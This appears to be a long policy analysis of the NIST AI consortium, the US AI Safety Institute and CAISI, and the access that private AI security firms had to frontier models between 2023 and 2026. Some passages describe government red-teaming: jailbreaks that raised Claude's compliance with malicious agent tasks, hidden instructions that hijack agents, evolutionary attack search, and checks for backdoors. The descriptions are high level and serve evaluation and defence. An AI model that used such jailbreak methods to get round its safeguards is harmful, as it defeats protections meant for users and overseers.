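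Members presented three pieces of work. One was about a voluntary template that organisations could use to report how they manage the risks described in AI 600-1. This work is the clearest sign that the consortium built on a NIST document after it was published. The template might also have helped security firms commercially, since companies filling it in may want to include test results from outsiders.

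Another presentation, on the misuse of AI models in chemistry and biology, covered how to assess a model's capabilities, identify ways an attacker might use it, and design the evaluation. Members could have discussed these questions of method without testing an unreleased model.

The work on safeguards was closest to what security firms sell. It looked at how to prevent deliberate misuse of models that customers use over the internet while the developer keeps the weights. NIST described the results as an assessment of the difficulties and next steps. Members may well have tried attacks on commercial models through ordinary accounts while preparing the assessment, but NIST mentioned no such tests and no special access to models.

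### The missing records

NIST had promised in its FAQs that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent". It published the list of working groups and a short account of the December meeting, but neither shows which firms did the work, what they disagreed about or whether NIST used their suggestions. In 2026, FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported that the agency had not publicly shared records of the group's meetings, goals or accomplishments, which is slightly too sweeping given what NIST had published.

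The working groups may have been active despite the lack of records. Much of their work apparently took place in private messages, and some of it concerned chemical and biological misuse, which NIST had good reason to handle carefully. A security firm could also have met its next customer in a working group without either company announcing it, so missing minutes are very weak evidence against small benefits of this kind.

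They are better evidence against a large benefit, such as early access to a frontier model. A start-up given such access through the consortium would have wanted to tell investors and customers, although a confidentiality agreement might have stopped it. NIST would also have had a success to report. The institute announced its testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, although Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024) reported that it withheld the texts because of "commercial sensitivities". The institute could have announced a consortium member's access in the same way.

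## August 2024 to February 2025: model access goes through separate agreements

On 29 August 2024, about six months after OpenAI and Anthropic joined the consortium, the institute announced a second agreement with each company. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the two memoranda of understanding set out how the institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after their public release. The institute would also work with the companies on measuring and reducing risks, and planned to work with the UK AI Safety Institute to suggest safety improvements to them.

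The UK AI Safety Institute had tested an earlier version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it in June 2024, and had shared the results with the US institute, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had also made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden administration, but the memoranda went further because they let the government examine the models.

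### The memoranda and the CRADA

| | Consortium CRADA | Memoranda of August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | NIST and each member, on the same terms | The institute and one developer at a time |
| Legal force | A contract under federal law | Not legally binding |
| Models | A member may contribute one, but need not | Major new models, before and after release |
| Who may use a model | NIST, and other members if NIST allows it | The institute |
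| Results of testing specific models | Left to separate agreements under the national security clause | The institute tells the developer, and has published summaries |
| Text | Public | Withheld |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the memoranda as non-binding, so the weaker legal document gave the better access. This is plausible because a developer has less to fear from signing an agreement it can leave.

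The CRADA was probably not enough to obtain unreleased models, since the institute negotiated with developers one by one. Of the 13 model developers on the founding member list, only OpenAI and Anthropic are known to have signed such a memorandum in 2024. The institute did not announce testing agreements with Google and Microsoft, also founding members, or with xAI until May 2026. Like the 2024 memoranda, those agreements covered models before and after release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

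The institute withheld the texts of the agreements, so outsiders cannot check how long each period of access had to last or whether the institute could bring in contractors. A clause allowing contractors would have given private AI security firms a way to reach the models through the government.

### The tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

The US and British institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024, and o1, which OpenAI released on 5 December. They gave their findings to the developers before release and published them two to four weeks afterwards. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* covers biology, cybersecurity, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* covers the same areas except safeguards.

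The institutes ran separate tests and discussed the methods and results with each other. In many of the tests, the model worked as an agent. The testers' software sent it a task and a list of tools, ran its proposed command inside a sealed virtual environment, returned the output and asked for the next step. This continued until the model succeeded or ran out of turns. Staff first tried this on practice tasks and corrected prompts or tools that were holding the model back. They described their period of access as limited but did not say how many days it lasted.

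The US institute's main hacking test was Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges from professional-level competitions. The institute gave each model ten attempts at each challenge and counted the challenge as solved if at least one attempt succeeded. The table shows the main scores, followed in brackets by the best score among the comparison models, which were all already public.

| Test | Institute | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
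|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench hacking challenges | US | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| Hacking tasks at "apprentice" level | UK | 36% (29%) | 36% (46%) |
| Improving machine-learning models | US | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| Software engineering | UK | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| General reasoning | UK | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

Many of these differences could be due to chance. The upgraded Claude scored 36% on the apprentice-level tasks in the first exercise and 46% in the second, where it served as a comparison model. With only 13 or 14 tasks at that level, this is about one more task solved. The clearest finding was on Cybench, where o1 solved everything that any comparison model solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them did. In their technical report on o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warn that they tested an early version that handled tools badly and did not yet have all its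 safeguards, and they make no claims about other versions.

In biology, Claude did significantly worse than human experts on most sets of questions about laboratory work. When the US institute gave it bioinformatics software, it did slightly better than the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. Such tools also helped o1. The British institute did not publish its biology findings for either model.

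The safeguard tests, which the institutes ran only on Claude, are closest to what a security firm sells. When the US testers put harmful requests to the model directly, 98% of its answers received the lowest score for helpfulness, according to US AISI and UK AISI (2024). The testers then tried four jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round the safeguards, and with each one at least half the answers scored four or five out of five. The British testers used a simple template against Claude as an agent, and its compliance with malicious tasks rose from 12.9% to 84.4%.

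A competent small firm could have done much of this work. Cybench is public, and so is HarmBench, the set of harmful requests the US testers used. Most of the jailbreaks were public ones with small changes. After 22 October, a firm with a paid account could have run similar tests on the released model, if Anthropic's terms of service allowed it, but the results would have come too late to influence the release.

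The firm would also have lacked the helpful-only version of Claude, which the US institute had. The institute's only reported use of that version was to grade answers, because an ordinary model might have refused to score the most dangerous ones. Neither technical report describes any work on a model's internals or on the developer's security, so the access was early but fairly shallow. Access later included more of the safeguards. Anthropic reported that both institutes had tested several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, a system for spotting jailbreaks, before the company deployed Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

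The institutes published the attacks' success rates but gave the attacks labels such as "Known Attack #1", which kept working jailbreaks out of circulation. Firms outside the arrangement, such as those selling filters, could see how often Claude's safeguards failed but not which prompts got past them. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) mentions the government tests without giving their results.

### Who else took part

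NIST says that staff of the two institutes carried out the tests. Outsiders mainly contributed test material. METR, a nonprofit evaluator and consortium member, had written just over half of the groups of tasks that the British institute used for software and reasoning. METR also assessed the new Claude separately, which Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* describes as a collaboration between METR and Anthropic. Developers made similar arrangements with other evaluators.

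Gray Swan AI was the only private AI security firm that the institutes named. It had developed AgentHarm, the set of malicious agent tasks, with the British institute. Gray Swan was not on the consortium's founding list, and nothing in the technical report suggests that it saw Claude before release. It still benefited, because a government ran its test on an unreleased frontier model and published the scores. A firm that writes a good benchmark can have it used this way without joining the consortium or having its own access to the model.

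Unnamed outside experts in offensive hacking also helped write the British institute's 32 private cyber tasks. Some of these experts may have worked for security firms, but writing test tasks does not require access to the model, and the institutes do not say that the experts had any.

For o1, the US institute brought in people from outside its staff, and all those it identified came from the government. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read records of the model's hacking attempts and judged how realistic the tasks were. Experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology.

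### The TRAINS Taskforce

The same agencies belonged to the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which the institute had set up a month earlier, on 20 November 2024. The taskforce brought together the institute, the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Institutes of Health and ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, it would develop new tests and carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming in fields from nuclear and biological security to conventional military capabilities. NIST does not say whether the help with o1 came through the taskforce.

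No private AI security firm was on the list of members. Some private organisations were involved because contractors run most of the national laboratories. Battelle, a nonprofit, manages the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, though the laboratory took part as an arm of the Energy Department. Jessica Baweja, a psychologist at the laboratory, said that the taskforce gave AI safety experts a chance to evaluate models before deployment (PNNL (2024)). An agency might have hired a security firm to help with its share of the work, but neither NIST nor the laboratory mentioned such a contract.

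The taskforce's subjects included cybersecurity, on which the consortium's security firms had the most to offer. The institute chaired the taskforce while also running the consortium's working groups. When it wanted more people to help examine models for dangerous hacking abilities, it turned to federal agencies, which had security clearances and did not compete for customers with the developers or with one another. By May 2026, according to NIST, the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies.

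### Scale AI

In February 2025, FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* described Scale AI as the first third-party evaluator authorised to assess models on the institute's behalf. Scale's main business is training data, not security, but its agreement is the closest to what a private AI security firm might have hoped for from the government.

Under Scale AI's announced plan, its research laboratory and the institute would together develop tests, which might cover subjects such as mathematics, reasoning and coding. A developer of any size could then have Scale run the tests on its model and choose whether to share the results with the institute and its counterparts abroad. Scale said the institute would use evaluation data to inform standards and policy, but did not explain how the institute would get data from a developer that chose not to share.

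The agreement gave Scale no right to access any company's model, and neither Scale nor the institute could make OpenAI or Google take part. In that respect Scale was in the same position as the smallest member of the consortium, although it was much better placed to approach developers.

Scale AI had announced its membership of the consortium, but neither its announcement of the testing agreement nor FedScoop's report mentions it. Membership may have helped Scale's staff get to know the institute's staff, but more than 200 other organisations were also members and did not get the same agreement.

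The agreement also gave Scale a selling point that ordinary members could not use under the CRADA. Scale advertised its tests as "AISI-approved" on its blog, *Company Updates & Technology Articles*.

It is much less clear whether anyone used the service. Scale promised details for interested companies "in the coming weeks", but there is no public record of a developer testing a model under the agreement. Developers could keep their results private, so some tests may have gone unreported, though Scale had a strong commercial reason to publicise a success. In a later post calling for a national evaluation framework, Scale cited the February 2025 agreement as part of its record but complained that the US government still had no standing, independent ability to assess frontier models. This suggests that the agreement had not become a regular route for testing them.

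### What Scale had that smaller firms lacked

Scale already worked for the companies whose models it hoped to test. A year earlier, Scale AI (2024) had listed Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Cohere, Anthropic and Nvidia among its partners. According to Scale AI, both OpenAI and the Defense Department's AI office used its evaluation product. The Defense Department office had also hired Scale for a year to work out how to test language models. A developer that sent Scale an unreleased model would already know the company and would probably be covered by confidentiality terms its lawyers had approved, while a ten-person firm would have to negotiate those terms from scratch.

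A large supplier was the practical choice for the institute, too. The scheme was voluntary, so it would work only if developers took part, and they were more likely to do so with a company they already paid for other things. Such a company, however, has a reason not to upset its customers. A small security firm that sold nothing to the developers would have been a more independent tester, but it would have had less to reassure them with.

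The agreement could still encourage a small firm. It showed that the institute was willing to let a private company test models on its behalf, and Scale argued that governments would struggle to build enough testing capacity themselves. Security was not among the subjects Scale named, which left room for a specialist, but the specialist would have needed a developer's trust before the institute's approval was of much use. Scale went on to other governments and announced a memorandum with South Korea's AI Safety Institute in October 2025 (Scale AI, 2025).

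## January 2025 to April 2026: a rewritten agreement, a renamed institute and little public activity

Donald Trump returned to the presidency six weeks after the consortium's members first met in person. His January 2025 executive order on AI focused on removing "ideological bias" and "engineered social agendas" from AI development, according to Biometric Update's *As Trump's AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked*. In February, Vice President Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" at an AI summit in Paris. The institute's staff had not been invited, as Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) noted.

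Days later, the administration was targeting the institute in its mass firings of probationary employees, mostly recent hires with weak job protection. Because the institute was little more than a year old, most of its staff were probationary. But it survived. Fortune (2025) pointed out that gutting it would have fit poorly with the views of the new Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, who had praised NIST's scientists and their AI work at his confirmation hearing.

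### The March 2025 revision of the contract

NIST sent the consortium's members a revised CRADA in March 2025. Wired reported it first, and the Australian trade magazine B&T summarised the story. NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members, and dropped the development of tools to identify and track misinformation. NIST had previously encouraged members to find and fix model biases related to gender, race, age or wealth. It now wanted them to reduce "ideological biases", and added language on economic competitiveness.

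In April, Whitford (2025) reported in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* that the order on ideological bias had begun to affect government scientists and their outside partners. It raised questions about whether Republican priorities would shape how NIST studied powerful AI systems. A small firm that disliked the new wording could do little, since NIST used the same contract for all members.

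The changes hardly affected security work. A firm that tests whether a malicious email can hijack a bank's assistant can call this red-teaming or cybersecurity without using the word "safety". The revision was worse for companies that audit systems for discrimination or detect synthetic media, because NIST had removed some of the work they had joined to do. A security firm that tests whether a model will help someone make a weapon might well call that AI safety, but it would probably have had to change only how it described the test.

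The reported changes concerned the research NIST wanted from members, and didn't affect access to models either.

### The institute becomes CAISI

On 3 June 2025 Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that people had used national security as a guise for "censorship and regulations" and promised that these would no longer limit innovators.

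CAISI's duties differed less from the institute's earlier work than Lutnick's language suggests. The institute already tested models for dangerous abilities under voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. CAISI would continue to make such agreements and lead unclassified evaluations of national security risks, concentrating on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons.

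The greater change was CAISI's attention to other countries. It would compare American AI systems with those of adversaries, track the adoption of foreign systems, and check those systems for backdoors and other covert behaviour. It would also represent American interests against foreign rules that the administration considered burdensome.

Two of these duties could help a private AI security firm. The U.S. Department of Commerce said CAISI could make voluntary agreements with "private sector AI developers and evaluators", and a firm that tests models is an evaluator in the ordinary sense of the word. Agreements like Scale AI's therefore clearly fell within CAISI's mandate, though they would not oblige any developer to hand over a model.

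Outsiders could more easily repeat CAISI's work on foreign models. By March 2026 CAISI had published two assessments of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose weights any security firm could download. This did not give firms access to OpenAI's unreleased models.

Lutnick's statement did not mention the consortium. It described CAISI as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and joint research on commercial AI, so a company reading it would have had little reason to approach the consortium about either.

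### Money and staff

Congress gave CAISI $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The money was part of $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement work, according to a letter from U.S. House members (2026) urging Congress to fund the agency fully. The think tank IFP estimated CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million because CAISI also had a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a federal technology fund. IFP estimated that even a limited version of CAISI would need $26 million a year.

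At a hearing in January 2026, members of Congress questioned the administration's proposal to cut funding for NIST as a whole by $325 million, PYMNTS reported. The final cut to NIST's laboratories was much smaller. Their funding fell by less than 2%, from $857.2 million in fiscal 2025 to $843.9 million in fiscal 2026, according to NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026).

NIST's *Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology Minutes* (2026) record that the agency planned to let staff numbers fall as people left rather than force job cuts, to hire more slowly outside its priority areas, and to cut back on grants and contracts. AI was one of the priorities, so CAISI was probably safer than most of NIST, but it was a bad time for a small firm to seek paid work from the agency.

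In December 2025 CAISI also invited AI experts to work with it through federal jobs, guest researcher posts and collaborations with nonprofits, according to ExecutiveGov. It needed them for 17 tasks that the White House had given it that summer. An engineer from a security firm could apply for a post, but the invitation included no obvious role for the firm itself.

The workload may partly explain why the consortium got so little attention. Even if all 290 or so members paid their $1,000 a year, the fees would total about $290,000, less than 3% of CAISI's annual appropriation. Organising work for that many members could easily cost more.

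### The consortium in the AI Action Plan

The White House published America's AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, with more than 90 recommendations. Over 25 of them name NIST, including one for it to convene "the NIST AI Consortium", a name NIST formally adopted only ten months later. The consortium would establish a "new measurement science", meaning methods and metrics that different organisations could reliably use to promote the development of AI. IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan* places this passage in the part of the plan on building an "evaluations ecosystem".

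The recommendation was good news for members who feared that the new administration would close the consortium. It could also cover security work, since one can measure how often attacks on a model succeed, but it didn't mention security or give members access to any models. The plan dealt separately with testing frontier models for national security risks, and in March 2026 NIST described that testing as CAISI's work.

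Another recommendation was to hold meetings at least twice a year where people could share what they had learned about building AI evaluations. In the March 2026 slides, NIST matched this recommendation to a series of public webinars run by its Information Technology Laboratory, although the consortium would have been an obvious host. More than 1,700 people registered for the March session, which was on international AI standards.

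### Sixteen months without a known meeting

There is no public record of a consortium meeting between the plenary of December 2024 and the end of April 2026. In June 2025, NIST's leaders told its advisory committee about a planned AI Acceleration Center, where NIST, CAISI and industrial partners would work together. NIST's *Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology Minutes* (2025) list external partnerships among the topics discussed but do not mention the consortium.

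By March 2026 NIST was planning to bring the consortium back. NIST's slides for the committee listed a "re-envisioned" consortium and a revised risk framework under future work. The minutes record a discussion of the consortium's "evolution" but no recent work by its members.

NIST's later statements also suggest a long pause. In July 2026 NIST expected the consortium's activities to "resume in earnest" the following month. NIST had said in its relaunch announcement that it was "restarting" the group on chemical and biological security, so at least that group must have stopped. The phrase "in earnest" allows for some activity in the meantime, and members may have kept in touch privately, but the working groups probably did little or nothing for most of this period.

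The pause did not end the contracts, and in 2026 NIST sent amendments to all original members whose CRADAs were still active. A small firm may therefore have paid at least one annual fee for a year without meetings.

It is unclear which part of NIST was in charge of the consortium. The institute had run the working groups in 2024, and in March 2026 NIST still counted the consortium's CRADA among CAISI's partnerships. But the slide about the consortium's future did not name a responsible unit, and one of the task groups planned for the relaunch would support ARIA, which belonged to the Information Technology Laboratory. Responsibility may have been moving from CAISI to the laboratory, or NIST may not yet have decided.

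METR, Scale AI, SecureBio and Carnegie Mellon appear in the list of CAISI's partnerships separately from the 290 or so consortium members, apparently because each had its own agreement with CAISI. All four had also been in the consortium from the start, so it seems that an organisation needed more than membership to work closely with CAISI. None of the named partners was a private AI security firm, although the list ends with "and more".

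### The consultation on AI agents

While the consortium was quiet, CAISI asked outsiders about the security of AI agents, a subject that security firms know well. On 8 January 2026 it published NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), and anyone could respond until 9 March. CAISI particularly wanted to hear from companies that build or use agents and from computer security researchers.

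CAISI asked about three kinds of risk. An attacker might manipulate an agent, for example by hiding instructions in a web page that the agent reads. Someone might have planted a backdoor in the underlying model. A model that nobody had tampered with might still do damage by pursuing the wrong goal. CAISI excluded the use of agents to carry out cyberattacks, so a firm that specialised in measuring offensive hacking had less to contribute than one that protected its customers' agents.

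The request was long, but CAISI marked nine questions as priorities for respondents with limited time, which helped small firms. Firms could respond without joining anything or paying a fee. Outside those nine questions, CAISI also asked what information model developers should give to companies that build agents on their models. A security firm could use its answer to argue for more openness from developers. CAISI did not offer respondents access to models.

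Respondents also had to accept that CAISI would publish their comments in full, so the consortium's CRADA gave a firm with an unpublished attack better protection, at least on paper.

CAISI received about 400 submissions. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) found wide agreement that agents bring new security threats and that worry about these threats discourages companies from adopting agents. Most respondents thought established cybersecurity principles still applied but needed adapting. They wanted the government to offer practical guidance, promote standards and help organisations share information.

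This consultation produced a better public record in a few months than the consortium had in two years. A security firm could see what its competitors had recommended and later check whether NIST had followed their recommendations.

CAISI staff had also built a working imitation of Google's office software, filled with thousands of realistic files generated by language models, to test whether hidden instructions would hijack an agent. They released an improved version of their testing code, which any firm could use for free.

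A second system automated the search for attacks using an evolutionary method, which generally means trying many variations, keeping the most successful and varying those again. CAISI staff built it because fixed tests often make a model look safer than it is against an attacker who adapts. The system also let CAISI compare how much effort it took to break different models. Some private AI security firms sell products of this kind, so CAISI was doing some work itself that it might have hired them to do.

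### The AI Agent Standards Initiative

In February CAISI put this work under a broader programme. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* set out plans to support industry-led standards, open-source protocols that let agents work with other software, and research on agents' security and identity. Identity matters because a bank's computer, for example, must be able to tell which agent is making a request and on whose behalf.

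A firm could take part by answering the January request or by commenting, until 2 April, on a separate paper about agents' identity and permissions. CAISI also planned listening sessions from April for the finance, health care and education sectors. Organisations had to apply by 20 March and describe their relevant experience, according to Pillsbury, a law firm. The sessions were about the difficulties of adopting AI, so they suited hospitals and banks better than companies selling security tools.

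None of this gave firms access to an unreleased model. They could still help shape the standards without a developer's cooperation, because many of an agent's weaknesses lie in the tools and permissions its owner has given it. But they could not check before release whether the next model would be easier to hijack.

### The agreement with OpenMined

The last of these efforts most directly addressed developers' reluctance to give outsiders access. On 27 March 2026 CAISI announced a CRADA with OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes free software for analysing data held by another organisation. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), the two would study how to test AI systems when the model, the data or the test itself must stay confidential.

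Suppose a security firm has a secret set of attacks and a developer has a secret model. The firm doesn't want to hand over the attacks, because the developer could train its model to resist those particular ones, and the developer doesn't want to hand over the model. With the right software, the two might run the test so that both receive the score but neither sees the other's material. This would remove some of the developer's reasons for refusing the test, although the firm would learn little from the score alone about why an attack worked.

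Only CAISI and OpenMined were parties to the agreement, which covered research into methods. The announcement did not name any developer that had agreed to provide a model or mention a role for the consortium's members. But OpenMined's main software, PySyft, is open source, so a security firm could download it and propose such a test to a developer directly.

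## May to December 2026: the consortium is relaunched while government testing becomes less public

NIST relaunched the consortium on 29 May 2026, almost 18 months after its only publicly recorded meeting. It removed "safety" from the name, called for new members and replaced the five working groups with six task groups. Between May and December, CAISI signed testing agreements with more developers, but it lost its second director of the year and published much less about what it found.

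### A broader purpose

In its 2023 call for members, reprinted as *Federal Register Notice* (2025), NIST sought techniques and metrics for "safe and trustworthy AI", particularly for the most advanced systems. NIST (2026) kept much of that sentence in the new notice but dropped the word "safe" and the reference to advanced systems, and instead sought techniques that would "promote the development and use of AI". The loss of the reference to advanced systems probably matters more to a security firm, because a group that studies AI in general has less reason to ask a developer for a frontier model.

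NIST also gave the consortium some openly commercial aims, such as promoting the use of American AI technology.

Joining remained easy. NIST again promised to take complete applications in the order they arrived and told applicants to leave out proprietary information. It estimates that the form takes about five minutes, sets no deadline, and expects to review applications about twice a year. All applicants are screened. NIST encourages foreign organisations to apply, which is useful to firms like Citadel AI in Japan.

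### Six task groups in place of five working groups

NIST has not explained how the new groups relate to the old ones. The table pairs them by subject, and some of the pairings are loose.

| Working group, 2023 | Nearest task group, 2026 | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Management for Generative AI | Annotation for AI Risks & Validity; AI Documentation Cards | Assessment tools and templates instead of a general guide |
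| Synthetic Content | None | Authentication of digital content is only a possible topic |
| Capability Evaluations | AI Evaluation and Measurement Methods; AI TEVV Zero Draft | Evaluation in general, with no emphasis on dangerous abilities |
| Red-Teaming | None, though BENGAL covers attacks on language models | No group writes red-teaming procedures for developers |
| Safety and Security | Chemical and Biological Security | One kind of danger instead of the risks of powerful models generally |

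**AI TEVV Zero Draft.** TEVV stands for testing, evaluation, verification and validation, which check whether a system meets its design requirements and suits its intended use. The group writes "zero drafts", early versions of standards that NIST submits to private standards bodies to develop. A security firm could gain a lot from joining the group if customers later require tests that follow the standard. But the private bodies can rewrite a draft, so the firm would have to take part in their work too, at its own expense.

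The **Annotation for AI Risks & Validity** group supports NIST's ARIA programme by helping build a tool kit for judging risks and impacts. Annotation usually means having people label data, for example by marking which of a chatbot's replies broke a rule. Security firms do this whenever they score an attack.

**AI Evaluation and Measurement Methods** collects and ranks the open problems in evaluating AI. A firm could bring it practical questions, such as how many attempts a tester needs to estimate an attack's success rate reliably.

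The **Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL)** group is the closest to a security firm's work. It will work with IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, on ways to reduce misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and susceptibility to attack. Susceptibility to attack would be familiar to a firm that tests whether hidden instructions can hijack a bank's assistant. However, the group's goal is to make language models dependable enough for intelligence analysis, and NIST has not said which models it will study. Intelligence agencies also tend to be secretive, so a firm might find it hard to tell customers what it learned.

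**AI Documentation Cards** will produce standard templates for describing datasets, models, systems and tests. NIST cannot make developers use them, but if developers did, outside firms might learn more about how a model was built and tested without negotiating for the information.

**Chemical and Biological Security** is the only group that NIST described as restarting. It was not one of the five groups in the 2023 contract, so it probably began as a smaller team within one of them. Its members share what they learn about measuring AI in these fields. That work suits SecureBio, a nonprofit, better than it suits most security companies.

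The biggest loss for security firms was the dedicated red-teaming group, which firms specialising in that work could ask to join in 2023. Members can still attack systems as part of the work on BENGAL or TEVV, and NIST may consider red-teaming just one kind of testing that doesn't need its own group.

Cybersecurity may return to the consortium's work later. PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026), a summary of the notice, lists cybersecurity among the consortium's focus areas, along with privacy engineering, high-security AI data centres and monitoring after deployment. Work on data centre security would suit a company like Fortanix. None of these areas had its own task group at the relaunch, but NIST said it expected the consortium's activities to broaden.

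### The amended contract

Existing members did not have to reapply, but NIST said in its announcement that they must sign an amendment. It wrote in the Federal Register only that it "may" ask them to. It then sent all of them drafts of the amendment.

In 2023, anyone could read a reference copy of the contract. NIST now offers its template to "qualifying applicants", so outsiders cannot easily check whether the contract still contains the terms that most affected small firms.

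It is unclear whether the consortium still charges its $1,000 annual fee. PolicyRisk describes joining as free, but this is weak evidence because the site makes similar remarks about extra costs in its summaries of unrelated notices, such as those on wood panels and shipping lanes. NIST does not mention a fee in its announcement or its answers to members' questions. An applicant should assume that the fee still applies until it sees the contract.

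The rule that puts inventions from the consortium's work into the public domain probably still applies. NIST presented the amendments as reflecting the consortium's new direction, and clauses that an amendment does not address normally stay in force. NIST has as much reason as before to want shared tests free of patents.

The treatment of national security may have changed more. The original contract kept the results of testing specific models out of the consortium and left them to separate agreements. According to PolicyRisk, the 2026 notice allows for separate national security research groups, where NIST and eligible members might work together. Members would face extra security requirements, and NIST alone would choose the participants. It would set the rules for classified work after the launch.

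This could eventually help a firm that measures how well models can hack, since the old contract excluded the firm's most valuable results. But NIST has only allowed for such groups and has not announced any. It could also create one without obtaining any developer's unreleased model.

### Named participants and a single public statement

NIST's answers to members' questions, published in July 2026, set much stricter rules for participation than one might expect from a voluntary group. Each member had to name in its contract everyone taking part, including informal or temporary helpers. A new person could not start until NIST had returned a signed amendment naming them, and NIST planned to process such changes only after finishing the round of amendments then under way.

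A ten-person firm can easily list its staff once, but it will find the rule more annoying when it hires a specialist or wants a freelancer's help for an afternoon. The rule could also reduce informal contact, which was one of the better reasons for a small firm to join. If a developer does not name the engineer who runs its red team in its contract, that engineer cannot drop in on a task group's call, and the small firm loses a chance to meet them.

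The rules on publicity are even stricter. The approved statement describes members as collaborating with NIST to establish a new measurement science, and ends with the disclaimer about commercial products. When someone asked whether a company could say on LinkedIn that it was excited to be a member, NIST replied that members should make no public statements beyond the approved text and that it would take "appropriate action" if they did.

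Members may repost NIST's own announcements about its AI work. Read literally, this means a firm should not share a trade magazine's article about the firm's admission to the consortium.

A member that wants to publish an opinion article must send the draft to the consortium's staff, who pass it to NIST's public affairs office for clearance. NIST does not say whether this applies to all of a member's articles or only those about the consortium. The narrower reading is more sensible, but a small firm that often comments on AI security has reason to ask before it signs. NIST has set no time limit for its review, and journalists want comments within hours.

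These rules remove most of membership's value as a credential. Quick Heal, for example, would need NIST's permission to repeat what it said in 2024 about India's cybersecurity industry. A bank reading the approved statement would learn that the firm works with NIST on measurement, but that NIST has not assessed what it sells.

Like the limits in the original contract, the restrictions protect buyers and also apply to large competitors. But a large company has other ways to reassure customers, while a start-up may have very few.

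### After the planned restart in August

NIST had expected activities to resume in August 2026, but there is no public record of a task group meeting, finished work or a list of new members between then and early December. The groups may still have started on time. NIST promised the full list of activities, with their goals and outcomes, only to members, and the publicity rules discourage members from describing the work.

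The name nearly changed again in late September, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications. According to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the order gave the new term the meaning "artificial intelligence" already had in federal law. By 30 September NIST had retitled its main AI web page *Super intelligence*.

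NIST updated the consortium's joining page on 20 October. The page is still headed "NIST AI Consortium", but its text now invites organisations to help build a measurement science for super intelligence. The new term covers the same technology, so it gives security firms no reason to think the consortium now works mainly on frontier models.

The list of expertise on that page has 11 fields, compared with 17 in 2023. It no longer includes red-teaming, but it does include "Super Intelligence security vulnerabilities", so a private AI security firm still has an obvious reason to apply. As before, members may also contribute models, but NIST does not require developers to do so.

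### CAISI's agreements with five developers

While NIST prepared the relaunch, CAISI added to the separate agreements that gave it access to models. On 5 May it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios reported that its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, first signed in 2024, continued under updated memoranda.

xAI was not a founding member of the consortium, while nine of the 13 model developers on the founding list had no announced testing agreement even after May. A developer's place in the consortium therefore had little to do with whether the government tested its models.

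NIST said in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, for which developers frequently supplied versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. This access went considerably further than in the published tests of 2024, in which the institute reported using a helpful-only model just to grade answers.

The agreements also support testing in classified environments, and experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. NIST's announcement did not mention private testers, though a security firm might still be working for CAISI under an unannounced contract.

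Within a week the Commerce Department removed the announcement from its website. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the link first produced an error message and later led to CAISI's site. NIST's copy is available, so the deletion does not mean the agreements ended.

### Changes of director and fewer public reports

CAISI had already lost one director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee who left in April after four days in the job. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials removed him once the White House realised where he had worked. Anthropic was in a dispute with the administration at the time.

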